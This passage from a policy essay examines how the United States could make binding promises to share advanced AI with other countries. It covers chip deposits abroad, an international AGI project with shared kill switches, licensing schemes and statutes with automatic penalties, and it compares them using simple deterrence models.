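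Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The original American and Soviet draft banned only the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade, insisted on a right to civilian nuclear technology in return. The comparison is imperfect, because some scholars doubt that the treaty was such an exchange, and some studies link civilian assistance to later weapons programmes.

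Because the threat comes from abroad, the pact could survive weak checks in the United States. It can also hold in versions of the model where one side cannot see the other's research or discoveries, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far away. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect agreements that rely on inspection and retaliation to be more stable than automatic rules in most circumstances, because a country that detects cheating can respond at once.

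But the pact stops protecting the laggard once the breakthrough gives the leader a decisive lead. In the model, the leader keeps that final discovery and the laggard has no further moves. The pact does not help countries that could never race either. The leader has no selfish reason to share with a poor country that hoped for subsidised AI under *Chips for Peace* (the last row of the table). The model also assumes that leaders care about the distant future, but a president near the end of a term may not mind if the race resumes under a successor. If AI speeds up research, the leader could gain several discoveries before the next handover and no longer need the pact.

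### Computing capacity abroad

A country does not need to trust a promise about something it already holds. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place AI chips in a country it has little control over and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

This solves a problem with ordinary deposits. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and break the promise the next day. Chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them. They might also remain an effective deterrent for longer than money, because losing money would matter less to a country that AI had made much richer.

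Suppose that the United States places a share h of its AI computing capacity abroad and would lose all of it by breaking the promise. Suppose also that doing so would raise the value of the remaining capacity by a proportion g. The breach is unprofitable if

g < h / (1 − h).

With a quarter of the capacity abroad, the promise holds as long as a breach would raise the value of the capacity at home by less than a third. With half abroad, the limit is 100 percent. These limits stay the same if all computing capacity becomes ten times as valuable, whereas a fixed fine would then deter far less. Still, a government that expected to dominate its rivals might put the gain well above 100 percent.

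The United States is far from placing half of its computing capacity abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Much of the rest belongs to other countries, including China, so losing it would not hurt an American president.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a larger shift, in which a group of countries would together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which began as an intergovernmental organisation for communications satellites. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. A longer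 version, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, argues that a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, because members who fear one another will demand checks.

Some parts of this design would survive a hostile president better than others. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A president could send troops into the American half of the data centres and try to disconnect the kill switches. He could not easily do this in the half outside the United States, but the American half might be enough for his purposes if he could also obtain a complete copy of the weights.

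Partners could also ask for the models themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe how a leader might deliver a model to secure chips in another country, which could then run the model privately but not copy its weights. Because the leader could not take the model back, this would protect a promise to share benefits better than yearly deliveries would, though the model would lose value as newer ones appeared.

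All these arrangements have to be in place before the lead is decisive. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging countries to bargain hardest while they still have military and economic leverage. According to Just Security, no formal agreements among like-minded states yet guarantee access to AI. Even a deposit made in time would need renewal as its chips age, and a president could refuse to license replacements.

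### Seizure, cost and bad terms

The host might take the chips even if the United States had kept its word, or threaten to take them to win some other dispute. Kill switches create the same danger. If ten governments could each shut down a project alone, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of abusing that power in a given year, the chance that at least one would abuse it that year would be about 18 percent.

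Aarne and Petrie describe a safer system, in which chips need an operating licence from only one of several major states. Nobody could then shut down a rival unless all the others agreed. But if the United States were one of those states, it could license its own chips and the system would not bind it. A better compromise might be to let a majority of the other partners suspend US access.

The United States could also try to recover the deposit by force. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike the holder and the main target at the same time. This would be harder than attacking the main target alone, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a country with a decisive lead.

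The cost would be high. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so a quarter of one year's spending would be almost $170 billion. But the companies could use the equipment, and they may want to build abroad anyway. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes growing local opposition to data centres in the United States, while some other countries offer abundant energy and faster permits.

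Partners would also need to know how much capacity remained in the United States. A deposit that looked like half the total might be only a fifth if the government had built secret data centres. Finding them could require inspections that a president would resist, and partners would need to treat a refusal as a reason to withhold their own cooperation.

A promise that nobody can break is dangerous if its terms turn out to be wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders could not act. Perimeter made the threat more believable but left little chance to correct a mistake. The paper recommends research on fair ways to renegotiate commitments. Being able to make binding promises can also invite extortion, because rivals may demand promises that the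 United States has good reason to refuse.

As a partial remedy, each set of Aarne and Petrie's chip rules would expire after a period such as three months. Every major signatory would have to agree to change the rules, but if they could not agree, a majority could extend the old ones. The extension would prevent one country from shutting everything down by withholding its signature, but it could also keep a bad rule in force for years, because the same country could block any change.

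### A law for a passive Congress

When Congress is passive, a statute has the advantage of staying in force until Congress repeals it. The most useful laws would therefore continue the promise, or trigger a penalty, unless somebody acted to prevent it.

Patell and Guest cite the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent for automatic penalties. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could not protect Iran with a veto, because the sanctions would return without a vote.

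An American law could use similar defaults to repair some of the weak points that have appeared since 2025.

| Weak point | What the law could say | What a president could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Money lapses at the end of the fiscal year | The money never expires, or goes to an international fund in advance | Delay any payment not yet made |
| Recipients may be unable to sue | Named companies or partner governments may sue for fixed sums | Appeal, and comply slowly |
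| The president can dismiss agency heads | An inspectorate belonging to Congress checks deliveries | Refuse it access |
| Reports to Congress come late or reach few members | Reports have fixed dates, and a missing report counts as a breach | Send a false report |
| Emergency powers allow export bans | Those powers do not apply to promised deliveries | Look for another law |

Payment in advance is probably the most valuable of these terms. A president can withhold next year's money, but he cannot use a pocket rescission on money that an international fund has already received. Congress would have to approve several years of spending at once, which members may dislike because it weakens their control of the budget.

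The inspectorate should have the power to report but not to give orders, because it would then have a better chance of keeping its protection from dismissal. The law should also require long notice before the United States withdraws from the arrangement, because partners could not count on the courts to enforce a ban on leaving.

These laws would work better together with a deposit abroad. The inspectorate could send its findings to the foreign holder as well as to Congress, and the agreement could make a missed delivery or a missing report grounds for freezing American access to the chips. The freeze would not require a vote in Congress or a court order to the president.

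The model from the first section gives a rough comparison. Suppose one leader controls all the domestic checks, so they act or fail together, and these checks can punish a breach but not stop it.

| Reform | Chance that at least one check acts | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5 times the gain |
| Better laws raise the domestic chance to 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 times the gain |
| A foreign holder with a 0.5 chance of acting, but no better laws | 0.6 | 1.67 times the gain |
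| Both | 0.75 | 1.33 times the gain |

The figures are invented, and they are based on the assumptions that the foreign holder can impose as large a penalty as the domestic checks and that it acts independently of the president. An ally that depended on American troops or chips might be too afraid to freeze anything, so the best holder would be a country, or a group of countries, that could withstand a quarrel with the United States.
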